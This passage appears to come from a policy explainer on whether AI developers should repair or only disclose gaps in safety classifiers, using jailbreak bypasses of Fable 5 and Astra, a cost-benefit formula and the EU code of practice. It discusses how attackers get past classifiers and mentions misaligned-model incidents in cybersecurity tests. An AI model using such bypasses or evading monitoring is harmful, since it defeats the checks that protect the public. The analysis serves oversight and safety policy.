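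The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) turns some of this into commitments. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. For the most capable models, signatories agree to define in advance the level of risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce it, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

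The margin matters when the inputs are as uncertain as in the example. If the developer had set its limit at one added attack a year, an estimate of 0.8 would be within it. But if 13% of attackers persisted instead of 10%, the true figure would be 1.04.

### When documentation is enough

Whether to repair a gap depends on what the repair would gain and cost. Suppose it would prevent $k$ harmful uses a year, each of which does harm $H$ beyond what the person could have done anyway. It would also flag $f$ more harmless exchanges, at a cost of $c$ each, and take work and delay worth $K$. The repair is worth making if

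$$kH > fc + K.$$

If the repair isn't worth making, that doesn't mean the developer should release the model. When the remaining harm is severe and every repair is too expensive, the developer should withhold the model or the dangerous part of it. Documenting a gap and releasing the model anyway is therefore justified only under several conditions:

- The developer has measured the gap. Otherwise, $k$ is a guess.
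- The remaining harm is low, or another layer that doesn't share the gap prevents most of it.
- Further repair would cost more than it gained.
- A particular person or team is responsible for the gap, because $k$ and $H$ rise as attackers share methods and models improve.
- The developer has stated what event would make it reconsider.

Fable 5's remaining 5% meets some of these conditions. Anthropic measured the gap and kept working to reduce it. It also monitors for misuse after the fact. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Those cases show that this monitoring catches some attackers, but not how many it misses. Any conclusion that the remaining harm is low relies on Anthropic's own judgement of its tasks.

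The last condition was the weakest. Anthropic had said it would move quickly to update its defences if a public universal jailbreak appeared, but a narrow bypass that Amazon reported to the government reopened the decision. A better commitment would have covered any bypass above a stated severity, whoever found it, and specified who would judge the severity and how soon. After the suspension, Anthropic moved in this direction by opening a channel for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks, starting to set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promising to notify the government of significant findings.

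If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, $H$ was close to zero for that bypass. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, so on this narrow comparison the repair's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and documentation would have been enough. The repair still made sense for Anthropic because it helped get the model back online and gave some protection in case the method could have led to something worse. Taking the model away from all its users for 18 days is harder to justify, unless the government had evidence of a wider weakness that the public accounts leave out.

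OpenAI was right to restrict Astra's advanced cyber functions rather than only document the gap. By OpenAI's own assessment, the model can build exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A miss could therefore cause severe harm, and no other layer reliably prevents that harm once an attacker has a working exploit. For attacks that might still get through the public version, OpenAI is relying on its remaining layers and a round-the-clock response programme. It has not said what evidence would lead it to widen access through Daybreak Blue or to narrow it again.

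A decision to accept a gap also applies only to the model version the developer tested. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and $H$ rises with capability even if the classifiers' miss rate stays the same.

### What to publish

One objection to documenting gaps is that it can replace fixing them. A company that has disclosed a weakness can say it was honest, and then faces less pressure to do more. Mowshowitz is generally grateful for Anthropic's risk reports, but he complains that in the August report Anthropic concedes versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions. He also expects any leading developer to find a way around a risk threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Anthropic's own trust can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

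These are good reasons to attach conditions to disclosure, but secrecy would not produce more repairs. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic's reasoning only because the company publishes it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the section of the February risk report on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. That section isn't about classifiers, but outsiders could check a claim that a remaining 5% is harmless in the same way. This is easiest when a developer repeats the same test on each new version and publishes the result, since readers can then see whether the promised work reduced the gap.

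Disclosure can also lead a company to revise its own assessment of risk. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

The more serious objection is that disclosure helps attackers. In the safety-case example, it does so by raising $q$, the share of attackers who persist until they get help. How much $q$ rises depends on what the developer publishes. An attacker who learns that 5% of tasks got through still doesn't know which tasks or how. If learning this encourages a few more people to persist, and $q$ rises from 10% to 12%, the added risk goes from 0.8 to 0.96 attacks a year. A published jailbreak that works for almost everyone would raise it to 6.4.

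A developer can therefore safely publish success rates, hours of effort, false positive rates and its reasons for accepting the remaining gaps. It should share the wording of attacks and the exact subjects a classifier misses only with people who can help repair the gap. The EU code allows companies to remove details from their public summaries if those details would weaken the safeguards. Anthropic has promised to share significant jailbreaks and its repairs with the US government so that officials can test them independently. Security researchers treat software flaws in a similar way. When Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during OpenAI's tests, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

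Some gaps are safer to disclose after they are repaired. According to The Next Web, the fault that left requests from Anthropic's contractors unfiltered lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the company disclosed it in August. If Anthropic had announced the fault before fixing it, the contractors would have learned that nothing was checking their requests. After the repair, disclosure carried little risk and gave other developers a reason to check their own exemptions.

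Hiding how a safeguard behaves from the people it affects is harder to defend. Fable 5 launched with limits on its help with developing advanced AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the limits with a fallback to an Opus model. It had described the original limits in the system card, but the card runs to more than 300 pages. A notice shown when a safeguard takes effect reaches the user it affects, and gives an attacker little that a few test questions wouldn't reveal.
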